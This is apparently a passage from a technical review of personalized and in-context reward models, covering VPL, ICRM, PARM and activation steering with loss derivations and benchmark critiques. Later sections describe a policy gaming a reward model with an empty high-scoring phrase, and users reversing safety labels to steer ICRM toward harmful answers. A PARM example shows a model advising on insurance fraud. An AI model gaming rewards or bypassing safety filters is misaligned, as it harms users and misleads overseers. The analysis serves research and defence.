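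Kang proves a formal version of this intuition, measuring success by regret, which is how much less a user values the recommended answer than the best one available. Users are diverse enough for efficient learning if and only if their weight vectors λ span every direction in feature space that could change which answer is best. A simpler condition, that the average of λλᵀ over users has full rank, guarantees this. With enough diversity, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even if it simply acts on its current best estimate. Otherwise, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class.

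The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in some shared features, that the set of users is finite and that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by a minimum margin. Kang checked it in simulations that met the diversity condition. One simulation had ten users and ran for 400,000 rounds with one comparison per round, or about 40,000 per user, and regret levelled off within the first half. The theorem therefore shows when a population's data can reveal the right features, but it doesn't guarantee that a new user's first five answers will be enough to reveal what that person wants.

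### What happens with real people

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated users with one clear and stable criterion. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on choices made by real people. The data came from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of conversations about values and controversial topics. The median user had 7 comparisons in the first group and 22 in the second. To focus on cases where personalization matters, the study kept only people with at least five comparisons, questions that a language model rated as open to personal taste, and pairs of responses on which five automated judges disagreed.

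The table compares VPL and PAL with an ordinary pooled reward model, all built on Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

| Accuracy (percent) | VPL | PAL | Pooled Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 3 billion | 56.7 | 60.6 | 69.0 |
| Chatbot Arena, 8 billion | 54.9 | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| PRISM, 3 billion | 58.3 | 56.8 | 61.7 |
| PRISM, 8 billion | 58.2 | 54.2 | 64.3 |

The pooled model won every time. The margins of error are about 5 or 6 points for Chatbot Arena and just under 2 for PRISM, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

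However, the comparison was uneven. Ryan and colleagues trained the pooled model on the unfiltered data, because it doesn't need several comparisons from each person. That data included about 23,000 training examples from Chatbot Arena, while the filtered training set for that site had only 23 users. If those users were typical, they supplied around 235 comparisons in total, from which VPL had to learn both what makes an answer good and how people's tastes vary. The experiment therefore shows that a large amount of ordinary data is more useful than a small amount of personal data, but not whether VPL would add anything if both models had the same large dataset with users identified.

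Another of the paper's tests addresses that question more directly. SynthesizeMe, the paper's own method, has a language model propose reasons for a person's past choices, keep the reasons that help predict other choices, and write a short description of the person. Adding these descriptions to the pooled reward model, with or without some of the person's comparisons, improved accuracy slightly in some cases and reduced it in others. The largest gain was 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. The descriptions helped more when language models with no training on the dataset judged the answers from a prompt alone, raising accuracy by up to 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena.

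Kang calls the wider evidence mixed, citing a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalization often matched or beat personalized ones. One reason may be that people agree more than they do in the simulations. The pooled model, when built on a larger Llama model, predicted up to 71 percent of choices on Chatbot Arena, even though the researchers had selected pairs likely to divide opinion. On two-user UltraFeedback, the pooled model could predict only about half the choices correctly because the researchers had removed everything the users agreed on. Removing shared preferences makes it easy to see whether a method can identify a user, but it also removes most of what an ordinary reward model does well.

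Real comparisons are also harder to interpret than the two-type example, where the answers differed only in length. Two real answers may differ in length, tone, accuracy and opinion at once, and a single click doesn't show which difference decided the choice. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. With seven clicks per person, many explanations will fit equally well, so a correct posterior would stay wide.

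These are also the conditions that encourage posterior collapse. When a person's earlier choices barely improve predictions of later ones, the KL penalty outweighs that improvement, and VPL scores best on its training objective by ignoring the hidden vector. VPL's low scores on real users could come from collapse, from a vector that fits noise or from a reward network with too little data. One could check by giving the model one person's comparisons and another person's test questions. If accuracy stayed the same, the vector would not be improving predictions.

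Existing datasets may understate the value of personalization too. Chen and colleagues observe that the labellers for many of them followed a strict rubric, which removes most differences in taste before training begins. Poddar and colleagues created artificial users because no large dataset recorded the preferences of a diverse population. Companies that run chatbots can observe one person over hundreds of conversations, but Ryan and colleagues found no public dataset like this. Most of the people they studied had provided fewer than 25 comparisons.

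## How can a reward model update on comparisons placed in its prompt?

VPL and NP-BTL learn to turn a person's comparisons into a vector, which requires training data that records who made each choice. ICRM (Hong et al., ICML 2026) is a language model that takes the steering comparisons as text, followed by the answer to be scored, and uses no user vector. Users can change its judgements by putting different comparisons in the prompt.

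### From a prompt to a Beta distribution

ICRM's input begins with N steering comparisons. Each contains a prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, under headings such as "Chosen" and "Rejected". A new prompt and a single answer follow. Hong and colleagues included no written instructions, so the model has to infer the wanted preference from the comparisons alone.

ICRM's last layer returns two numbers instead of one, a utility u and a confidence s. To compare answers A and B, ICRM runs once on each, with the same steering comparisons in front, and combines the four numbers:

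μ = σ(u_A − u_B)

τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1

The function softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s) turns any number into a positive one. The result is the distribution Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) over z, the probability that A is preferred to B. Its mean μ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. The concentration τ is the sum of the two Beta parameters, and the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1), so a larger τ gives a narrower distribution around the same mean.

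If the steering comparisons show someone choosing short, direct answers, ICRM might give the blunt reply to the panicking speaker a utility of 1.5 and the warm one 0.4. The gap of 1.1 gives μ = 0.75. If the confidences are 1.0 and 0.5, τ is 3.3 and the output is about Beta(2.5, 0.8), with a standard deviation of 0.21. If they are 10 and 9, τ is 20 and the output is Beta(15, 5), with a standard deviation of 0.09. Steering comparisons from someone who likes reassurance could reverse the utilities without changing the weights.

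Because ICRM scores each answer separately, ranking 100 candidates takes 100 runs, whereas judging every pair would take 4,950. Swapping A and B swaps the two Beta parameters, so the order of the answers cannot affect the result. The drawback is that the confidence in a pair is the sum of two values, one per answer, each computed without using the other answer. If B is an exact copy of A, z should be 0.5 with no uncertainty, but the Beta distribution will still be wide if those values are low.

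Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer instead of a distribution for each pair. Hong and colleagues get one by multiplying the model's two outputs, softplus(s) × u, which they call a heuristic. The Bradley-Terry model defines utilities only up to an added constant, but that constant can change how these scores rank answers. Suppose A has a utility of 1 and a softplus confidence of 3, while B has a utility of 2 and a softplus confidence of 1. The scores are 3 and 2, so A ranks first, although μ favours B. Subtracting 3 from both utilities leaves every Beta distribution unchanged, but the scores become −6 and −1, and B ranks first. The training loss depends on the utilities only through their differences, so it doesn't determine which ranking the policy will learn from.

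### What is Bayesian about it

The unknown quantity is z, the probability that answer A is labeled the winner over answer B. Each combination of an answer pair and a set of steering comparisons has its own z. The observation is a single label on that pair, which has likelihood z if A wins and 1 − z if B wins.

Hong and colleagues treat steering comparisons as evidence about a criterion that also applies to the new pair. ICRM can't add them to a tally because they aren't votes on that pair. Formally, the evidence belongs in the prior over z. If the comparisons show somebody repeatedly choosing terse answers, the prior should favour the terser reply before anyone labels the new pair. But no formula exists for this prior, so the training loss uses a uniform Beta(1,1) instead. The steering comparisons can therefore affect the prediction only through the network's input.

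Like VPL, ICRM uses amortized variational inference, but its approximate posterior is the belief about z after seeing the label for a pair of answers. The label exists during training, but the network doesn't receive it as an input. When ICRM is used, the pair has no label yet, so the output is a prediction based on the labels of similar pairs.

The language model's weights stay fixed as it reads the comparisons, but its internal activations change, which changes u and s. The system doesn't explicitly multiply a prior by a likelihood, as the driving robot did after each answer, so whether this resembles Bayesian updating depends on what the network has learned. For example, if each choice depends only on the shared criterion, Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the comparisons come in. NP-BTL averages the comparisons, which guarantees that their order doesn't affect its output,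 but a language model that reads them as a list may well return different numbers when the list is shuffled.

### The loss

Let A be the answer that won, and let q be the Beta distribution that ICRM outputs. The loss for the pair is

−E[log z] + (λ/N) KL(q ‖ Beta(1,1)),

where the expectation is over z drawn from q, and λ is a constant that the developer chooses. Hong and colleagues adapted it from Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, who used the same two terms to train image classifiers.

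The first term rewards distributions that put high probability on the observed choice. For a Beta distribution it has an exact formula,

E[log z] = ψ(μτ) − ψ(τ),

where the digamma function ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. If the Beta parameters are whole numbers a and b, the expression reduces to −(1/a + 1/(a+1) + … + 1/(a+b−1)). Beta(3,1) and Beta(15,5) both have a mean of 0.75. The first gives −0.333 and the second −0.296, while certainty that z = 0.75 would give log 0.75, or −0.288. Uncertainty thus costs something even when the mean is the same.

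If this were the whole loss, the best output would be certainty that z = 1. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites proofs of similar results for evidential deep learning, a family of methods that train one network to output a distribution over probabilities. The distribution that minimizes the loss puts all its mass on a single point, so minimizing the loss gives no reason to expect the distribution's width to be well calibrated.

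The KL term prevents this collapse. It is zero for a uniform output and grows as the output becomes narrower or more lopsided. For Beta(a,1) it equals log a − 1 + 1/a. Dividing λ by N weakens the penalty as the prompt gets longer, so that ICRM's output stays close to uniform after one steering comparison and can become more confident after sixteen. The division happens only in training, so users don't need to set anything.

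The table gives the loss for several possible outputs when the first answer won.

| Output | −E[log z] | KL from uniform | Loss if λ/N = 1 | Loss if λ/N = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Beta(2,1) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Beta(5,1) | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| Beta(11,1) | 0.09 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Beta(101,1) | 0.01 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 0.37 |

Beta(2,1) does best with the full penalty, and Beta(11,1) does best with a tenth of it. Outputs more extreme than these lose more through the penalty than they gain in fit.

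### A barrier near certainty

The slope of the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the utility gap is −(1 − μ). The slope approaches zero as μ approaches 1 but stays negative, so the gap can grow without limit.

ICRM's loss turns upwards instead. Write ε for 1 − μ. As the mean approaches 1, the second Beta parameter, ετ, approaches zero, and the distribution piles up against z = 1. Its KL divergence from the uniform distribution then grows roughly as 1/(ετ). Hong and colleagues show that close to certainty the slope of the loss with respect to the utility gap is approximately

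(λ/N) / (ετ).

This slope is positive, so gradient descent pushes the gap back down, and the push gets stronger as ε shrinks. With λ/N = 0.1, τ = 12 and μ = 0.999, the slope is about 8. The Bradley-Terry slope at the same point is −0.001, which still pushes the gap up, but only weakly.

The barrier depends on τ staying finite. In this example, raising τ from 12 to 120 cuts the slope to about 0.75. Near certainty, the slope of the loss with respect to τ is roughly −(λ/N)/(ετ²), so gradient descent also raises τ, which lowers the barrier. The gradient result alone therefore doesn't establish whether training could overcome the barrier by driving μ towards 1 and τ towards infinity together.

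### The best output for a single pair

Hong and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 rules out that escape, at least when μ and τ can take any values independently. To prove this, let m = N/λ, so that the penalty's weight is 1/m.

1. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution is E[log q(z)], because the uniform density is 1 everywhere. The loss is therefore −E[log z] + (1/m) E[log q(z)].
2. Taking out the factor 1/m gives (1/m) E[log q(z) − m log z], which is the same as (1/m) E[log(q(z) / z^m)].
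3. The density of Beta(m+1, 1) is (m+1)z^m. So z^m is that density divided by m + 1.
4. Substituting this gives a loss of (1/m) KL(q ‖ Beta(m+1, 1)) + (1/m) log(m+1).
5. The second part is a constant. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when q is exactly Beta(m+1, 1).

The unique best output is thus Beta(1 + N/λ, 1). Its concentration, 2 + N/λ, is finite, and its mean, (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ), is always below 1. With a general prior Beta(α₀, β₀), the same steps give Beta(α₀ + N/λ, β₀).

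| λ | N | Best output | Mean | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Beta(2,1) | 0.667 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 16 | Beta(17,1) | 0.944 | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | 1 | Beta(11,1) | 0.917 | 2.40 |
| 0.1 | 16 | Beta(161,1) | 0.994 | 5.08 |

In the first row, ordinary Bayesian updating turns a uniform prior and one vote for A into Beta(2,1). *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) calls this simple counting. The other rows show the posteriors that 16, 10 and 160 unanimous votes on the pair would give. But each training pair has only one label, and the steering comparisons concern other prompts and answers. The loss is a standard variational bound only when λ/N = 1. For other values, Hong and colleagues describe it as a tempered objective, and their choice of λ and division by N determine the number of imaginary votes.

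Joo and colleagues interpret the constant differently. They wanted a weaker prior than the uniform one, but such priors made training unstable, so they kept the uniform prior and shrank the KL term. After training, one can multiply both Beta parameters by λ to recover the posterior under the weaker prior. For λ = 0.1 and N = 1, this turns Beta(11, 1) into Beta(1.1, 0.1), which is the correct posterior after one vote if the prior is Beta(0.1, 0.1). That prior would suit someone who expects most pairs to have a nearly unanimous winner. Rescaling leaves the mean at 0.917 but lowers the concentration from 12 to 1.2. ICRM's formulas don't include this rescaling, so its concentration stays at 12.

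### The same mean from smoothed labels

Label smoothing is an older and simpler way to keep a classifier from becoming too certain. It replaces the label 1 with a slightly lower target, such as 0.95, and keeps the usual loss. With two options and smoothing strength s, the target is 1 − s/2, and the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability μ equals that target.

ICRM's best mean is such a target. Setting 1 − s/2 equal to (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ) gives

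s = 2/(2 + N/λ).

For λ = 0.1, the strength is 0.167 at N = 1 and 0.012 at N = 16. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with labels of 0.917 and 0.994 would have the same optimal utility gaps as ICRM, 2.40 and 5.08, without a Beta distribution, so the theorem's result about the mean is not specific to the variational method.

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) proves that label smoothing amounts to choosing the most probable value under a Dirichlet prior, which for two options is a Beta prior. For example, if z is the probability that A is preferred, then with a Beta(2,2) prior and one vote for A, the most probable z is 2/3, the same as the mean of Beta(2,1).

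Joo and colleagues object to label smoothing because it applies the same amount of smoothing however many labels an input has, whereas a posterior mean moves closer to the observed frequency as labels accumulate. This advantage disappears when almost every pair has only one label, as in most preference data. ICRM's smoothing varies with the number of steering comparisons in the prompt, not with the number of people who labelled the pair.

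The two losses still differ away from the optimum. At μ = 0.999, the label-smoothing loss with a smoothed label of 0.917 has a slope of 0.08, while the ICRM loss at τ = 12 has a slope of about 8, so ICRM corrects an overconfident mean much more strongly. ICRM also returns a concentration, which label smoothing doesn't.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem treats μ and τ as free numbers that can take the best value for each pair. In a real network, the same weights produce the outputs for every pair, so improving the outputs for one pair can worsen those for another. The targets can conflict even if each answer's utility can be set freely. Suppose the training data include three answers to one prompt, with A beating B, B beating C and A beating C. At λ/N = 0.1, the best gap for each pair is 2.40. But if A is 2.40 above B and B is 2.40 above C, then A is 4.80 above C. No set of utilities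 meets all three targets, so training results in a compromise between them.

Nor does the theorem cover labels that disagree. Suppose 75 percent of labellers would choose A, and the network cannot tell from its input which of them is answering. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive the best output for this more general case. If p is the true share who choose A, it is

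Beta(1 + pN/λ, 1 + (1 − p)N/λ).

With p = 0.75 and N/λ = 10, the distribution is Beta(8.5, 3.5), with a mean of 0.71. With N/λ = 160, it is Beta(121, 41), with a mean of 0.75. As the penalty weakens, the mean approaches the probability that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would fit. The concentration is 2 + N/λ regardless of the value of p or how many training comparisons support it, so τ probably does not measure evidence in the usual sense.

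Hong and colleagues claim that the theorem guarantees that reward model over-optimization is prevented. They use the term partly to mean that the fitted probabilities move towards 1 during training, and in that sense the claim holds for a single pair with free outputs. But a policy trained against ICRM may still raise its score while true quality falls. Such failures come from answers unlike those in the training data, and the theorem doesn't limit the utility of an answer that was never in a training pair. The last layer can return any number, so a language model might still find an empty phrase that scores 7. Tempering is also slight at the setting used for most of the experiments. With λ = 0.1 and sixteen steering comparisons, the loss is lowest at a mean of 0.994.

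### How Hong and colleagues trained it

They started from two language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with about 4 and 3 billion parameters. Both were base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet trained on instructions or preferences. They chose base models to keep existing preferences from influencing the results.

The labelled pairs came from Skywork-Preferences-v0.2, a public collection of comparisons for training reward models. For each target pair, the researchers placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 other comparisons from the training data in the prompt. They left out examples longer than 16,384 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), so a prompt with 16 comparisons has room for only about 1,000 tokens per comparison, including both answers.

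Hong and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data on four graphics cards, in 512 steps of 128 examples, or about 65,000 examples. They tried λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The average μ rose during training under all three, and smaller values of λ led to higher μ and τ later on. The theorem predicts the same direction, but a trend in averages doesn't show that individual pairs come close to their best outputs. For most later tests, they chose the Qwen model with λ = 0.1, which had followed mixed preferences most accurately.

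ICRM's training does little to make the network use the steering comparisons. These come from the same training data as the target pair, and Hong and colleagues assume that each dataset reflects consistent preferences. A network could therefore learn those preferences in its weights, as an ordinary reward model does, and predict the labels well without using the examples. The loss penalizes extreme outputs but has no term that rewards using the context. VPL and NP-BTL, by contrast, were trained on simulated users who disagreed, so a model that ignored the context was often wrong. ICRM's choices still followed the steering comparisons in tests, even when these favoured the opposite of what it had learned. Part of that ability may come from the base models, since language models can often pick up a task from examples in their prompts without special training.

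### Steering with stated weights or internal activations

Some systems let users state their preferences directly. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that takes weights for objectives the developer has fixed in advance. The weights sum to one, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness.

PARM feeds the user's weights on the objectives into the network through a variant of LoRA that replaces the correction BA with BWA, where W is a small matrix. Part of W is the same for every user, and the rest is a linear function of the user's weights. In the main experiments, the user-dependent part was a 4 by 4 matrix, so each adapted matrix depended on the user through only 16 numbers. Each training step draws random weights, calculates the preference loss for each objective and sums the losses using those weights, so one model covers the whole range of trade-offs.

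The reward model then guides a second, frozen language model as it writes. PARM gives a probability to each possible next token, and the system multiplies the frozen model's probability by PARM's probability raised to a chosen power. In one example, a user asks how to commit insurance fraud without being caught. The guided model recommends exaggerating the claim when all the weight is on helpfulness, advises keeping claims accurate and well documented when there is equal weight on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and refuses when all the weight is on harmlessness.

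Lin and colleagues trained PARM on 8,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured the range of good trade-offs by hypervolume, the area of score combinations that a method's results match or exceed. PARM reached 113.4, compared with 99.3 for two separately trained reward models whose outputs were combined at the time of use. A 7-billion-parameter PARM model could also guide a 65-billion-parameter language model.

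Stated weights such as 0.7 and 0.3 leave nothing to infer, whereas a few comparisons between long answers can fit many explanations. But PARM needs a separate set of labels for each objective before training, and it has no setting for a preference that nobody anticipated, such as blunt criticism of code but gentle criticism of poems. Hong and colleagues argue for comparisons because many preferences mix qualities that are hard to list in advance. PARM also takes the weights as given, so it has no posterior over what the user wants.

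Steering by activations starts from labelled examples, as ICRM does, but keeps them out of the prompt when it scores an answer. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses a frozen model with 7 billion parameters and at most 130 examples in most experiments. The method runs each example through the model and records the outputs of all the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. It averages each head's output over the examples and searches for the set of heads most useful for the task. To score a new answer, it inserts the averages at those heads, asks the model whether the answer meets the criterion, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

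The prompt stays short, so scoring takes no more computation with 130 examples than with five. But each new criterion requires its own search, which took 600 optimization steps in the experiments. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, a Qwen model steered this way was 77.2 percent accurate, compared with 74.6 percent when it instead had eight examples in its prompt. The steered version could use many more examples, so the difference doesn't show that activations convey a preference better than text does.

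An average of activations, like NP-BTL's average of comparisons, doesn't indicate how many examples went into it. ICRM has access to the number of comparisons in its prompt, and its loss pushes concentration higher as that number grows. This lets ICRM express growing confidence, but the loss pushes for the same increase whether or not the added comparisons are informative.

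## How well does steering by comparisons in the prompt work?

ICRM could in principle do well on its training loss without using the comparisons in its prompt. Hong and colleagues therefore needed tests in which the comparisons affect the result. The first used RM-Bench, which covers chat, safety, code and mathematics. In each domain, they put between 1 and 64 labelled pairs from the benchmark in ICRM's prompt and measured how often it scored the better answer of a held-out pair higher. They ran this with four random seeds. The fixed models they compared with ICRM received no steering comparisons.

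| Accuracy (percent) | Chat | Safety | Code | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRM, 1 comparison | 48.2 | 85.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| ICRM, 8 comparisons | 66.6 | 91.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
| ICRM, 64 comparisons | 70.1 | 95.4 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| Fixed Bradley-Terry model | 69.3 | 96.0 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B as a judge | 69.2 | 90.9 | 54.3 | 67.6 | 70.3 |

ICRM gained about ten points between one comparison and 64, and more than half of that gain came from chat. But 64 comparisons only brought it to the level that the fixed models reached with none. The standard deviation of ICRM's average across the four runs was 1.0 point, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.5, roughly the size of its lead. (The judge's four domain scores actually average 70.5, slightly above the published 70.3.)

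The fixed models tested are not the best available either. Hong and colleagues mention Skywork-V2, a later family of reward models trained on far more comparisons, as an example of strong performance, but did not test it. The 70 percent accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a fixed model can do on RM-Bench.

In ICRM's favour, it has only 4 billion parameters, while the Bradley-Terry baseline appears to be the 8-billion-parameter model that Hong and colleagues also used for mathematics training. Both learned from the same preference data, so ICRM's 60.5 percent with a single comparison is rather surprising. A model that had simply stored the training preferences in its weights should have done better. One explanation is that training with comparisons in the prompt made ICRM depend on them, so one unhelpful example could lead to wrong predictions. The spread between runs fits this explanation.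 The standard deviation fell from 12.6 points with one comparison to 3.2 with two in chat, and from 15.4 to 0.9 in safety.

Hong and colleagues did not report ICRM's accuracy with no comparisons or with comparisons from the wrong domain. Some of the improvement could therefore come from prompts looking more like the training prompts, which had up to 16 comparisons, rather than from the information in the labels. Adding the same comparisons to the prompts of fixed models lowered their accuracy, so the ability to use them does come from ICRM's training.

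### Reversing the labels

Reversing the labels is a better test of whether they matter. Hong and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every steering comparison and checked whether ICRM then preferred the worse answer in new pairs. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons about safety, and HHH Alignment, which tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers.

When the labels in its prompt were reversed, ICRM agreed with the reversed labels more often as the number of comparisons grew, in up to 89 percent of cases. A model that ignored the comparisons would have scored below 50 percent, because its training had taught it the opposite preference. For example, a model that agreed with the original labels 85 percent of the time would agree with the reversed ones only 15 percent of the time. ICRM's result is the clearest evidence that its judgements depend on the labels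 in its prompt.

Reversal changes behaviour a lot but takes little information to specify. ICRM can already distinguish the safer answer, so it only has to infer whether the user prefers that answer or the other one. To learn that somebody likes blunt criticism of code but gentle criticism of poems, it would have to infer which qualities matter and when. None of the experiments tested ICRM on the choices of identified individuals, such as the Chatbot Arena and PRISM users on whom VPL did poorly.

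### Reversing some of the labels

Hong and colleagues next took steering comparisons from SafeRLHF and flipped a share r of the labels, varying r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The test pairs came from *princi/pal*, a game about moral dilemmas. For each r, they recorded the share of test pairs on which ICRM chose the answer that people had not preferred. Their ideal is for this share to equal r, so that flipping 30 percent of the labels reverses 30 percent of the decisions. The calibration error is the average absolute difference between the two shares over the 11 values of r.

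ICRM's error fell from 0.099 with eight comparisons to 0.076 with 64. It was lower than the error of Qwen3-4B used as a judge at every number of comparisons tested.

| Strategy | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Always keep the original preference | 0.50 |
| Choose at random | 0.27 |
| Follow the majority of the labels on every pair | 0.18 |
| ICRM, 8 comparisons | 0.099 |
| ICRM, 64 comparisons | 0.076 |

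So ICRM's response changes gradually as the mixture changes. The result is more impressive because the reversal had to carry over from steering comparisons about safety to test pairs about moral dilemmas.

The improvement from eight comparisons to 64 is less certain, because rounding could explain it. A tenth of eight labels is not a whole number. If Hong and colleagues rounded to the nearest label, even a perfectly proportional model would have an error of 0.027 with eight comparisons and 0.003 with 64, a difference about as large as the improvement. They also used this analysis to choose among four versions of ICRM, so the reported error is the lowest of four, but all four versions did better than the judge.

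### Is matching the proportion the right goal?

A Bayesian who treats the flipped labels as mistakes does worse on calibration error. Suppose a person applies one criterion, preferring either the safer answer or the less safe one, but makes a mistake 30 percent of the time. Both preferences start out equally likely. Of ten steering comparisons, seven favour the safer answer and three favour the less safe one. Each label multiplies or divides the odds by 0.7/0.3, so the odds that the person prefers safer answers are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

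For a new pair, the probability that this person picks the safer answer is then about 0.69. A Bayesian forced to choose should pick the safer answer every time. The share of reversed decisions would then be zero, which the measure would count as an error of 0.3. If the person's future labels are also wrong 30 percent of the time, always choosing the safer answer matches 70 percent of those labels. Reversing a random 30 percent of decisions matches only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent.

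Matching the proportion makes more sense if 30 percent of the group that supplied the labels hold the opposite values and the designer wants the group's decisions to reflect both sides. Even then, reversing 30 percent of the pairs doesn't give each person the answer they want, because ICRM has no information about who is asking.

A deterministic model can also match the proportion without estimating it. Suppose ICRM has learned utility gaps of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 in favour of the original answer for three pairs, and a few flipped labels lower every gap by 1. Only the first decision changes. If more flipped labels lower the gaps by 2 instead, the second changes as well. The share of reversed decisions therefore depends on how the learned gaps are spread across the test set, and the same model could give a different curve on a different set of pairs.

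Testing the probability μ itself would be more informative, since ICRM outputs one for each pair. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, μ for the original answer should be about 0.7 on a typical pair, even though the decision stays the same. Hong and colleagues counted decisions, so a μ of 0.51 counted the same as a μ of 0.99.

### Harmful preferences and safeguards

A user who can reverse a reward model's safety judgements can use it to train or select a language model that gives harmful answers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and propose restricting access to unsafe steering comparisons, monitoring for misuse, and keeping safety filters or refusal rules in force whatever preference the model infers. They did not test any of these safeguards.

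Restricting the comparisons is hard because a reversed comparison contains the same text as the original, with the headings "Chosen" and "Rejected" swapped. A filter that looks for dangerous text would flag both versions or neither. An effective filter would have to check which answer the label favours, perhaps by scoring both answers with a fixed safety model and rejecting sets of comparisons whose labels often contradict its scores.

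The graded response could make this problem worse. A model that followed the majority would ignore a few harmful labels among many harmless ones, but in the moral dilemma test the share of decisions ICRM reversed roughly matched the share of labels flipped. Someone who made three in every ten labels harmful could change a noticeable share of its judgements. A refusal rule outside the reward model avoids this weakness because the steering comparisons cannot alter it.

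### Answering and refusing

Developers may want to adjust how readily a model refuses requests. RM-Bench has one set of safety questions that a model should answer, because they are harmless, and another that it should refuse. Hong and colleagues took 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the steering comparisons from the first set and the rest from the second, then measured accuracy on both.

Raising the share of comparisons that favoured answering made ICRM more accurate on the harmless questions and less accurate on the harmful ones. The change was smooth for both base models. The Llama version covered a wide range of trade-offs, while the Qwen version was highly accurate on both sets with some mixtures of comparisons.

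The paper summarizes each curve by its hypervolume, the area of accuracy combinations that at least one mixture matches or exceeds. For example, if one mixture has accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 on the two sets and another has 0.6 and 0.9, the hypervolume is 0.72. Perfect accuracy on both sets gives 1. The Qwen version reached 0.94 with four comparisons and 0.99 with 32.

A hypervolume that high shows that the two goals barely conflict. If no mixture had exceeded 87 percent accuracy on both sets at once, the hypervolume could not have been more than 0.983. At least one mixture must therefore have done so, and a developer could use it for everyone. This is possible because the two sets contain different questions, so a model that recognizes harmful requests can answer one set and refuse the other.

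A harder test uses PKU-SafeRLHF, where the goals are helpfulness and safety. ICRM's hypervolume there was only 0.40 with 32 comparisons, but that may be close to the maximum possible. If the safer answer in every test pair were the less helpful one, the two accuracies would always add up to 1, and the hypervolume for five mixtures of the goals could be at most 0.42.

### Which part of the training helps?

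To find out which part of the loss makes ICRM steerable, Hong and colleagues trained four versions of the Qwen model on the same data, all with comparisons in the prompt. One used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Another used ICRM's loss without the KL term, which penalizes moving away from a uniform distribution. The other two included the KL term, one with a fixed weight of 0.1 and the other with a weight that shrinks as the number of comparisons N grows. The table shows the calibration error on PKU-SafeRLHF.

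| Training loss | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ICRM without KL term | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ICRM, fixed weight | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ICRM, weight divided by N | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The Beta distribution alone did not clearly help. The KL term accounted for most of the improvement, and dividing its weight by N helped only with longer prompts. Without the KL term, the errors were close to the 0.27 that random choices would give. These models probably followed the mixture of labels only weakly, rather than choosing at random, since their hypervolumes on the same dataset were 0.33 to 0.35 at N = 16 and N = 32, compared with 0.25 for random choices.

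The KL term may help because it keeps utility gaps small. Without it, a model can keep widening the gaps between winners and losers in the training data, and a few steering comparisons may be unable to overturn them. If this explanation is right, any method that limits the gaps should help. The obvious control is an in-prompt Bradley-Terry model with smoothed labels, since a smoothed label of 0.917 gives the same optimal gap as a fixed KL weight of 0.1. Hong and colleagues don't report this control, so the gain may come from regularization in general rather than from variational inference.

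It is also hard to tell why the changing weight helps. At N = 16 the weight is only 0.006, yet removing the KL term raised the error there from 0.13 to 0.25. The same network handles prompts of every length, so the stronger penalty on short prompts may have kept its utilities small on long ones too. The ablation gives one value for each setting and no spread across training runs, so differences of a few hundredths are hard to interpret.

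### Training a model on mathematics

The last experiment used ICRM as the reward for reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues placed eight comparisons from RM-Bench in its prompt, each with a correct solution as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. None came from the training problems, so ICRM had to judge solutions to those problems without being given the answers. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

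They trained the policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem (eight in this case) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They used no KL penalty, which would have kept the policy near its starting point. They compared ICRM with the fixed Bradley-Terry model and with an exact checker, which compares the final answer with the correct one. The test was MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

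| Reward | Correlation with correctness | MATH500 accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.2 |
| Exact checker | – | 50.4 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 0.663 | 51.4 |
| ICRM, λ = 0.5 | 0.685 | 50.2 |
| ICRM, λ = 0.1 | 0.691 | 53.8 |

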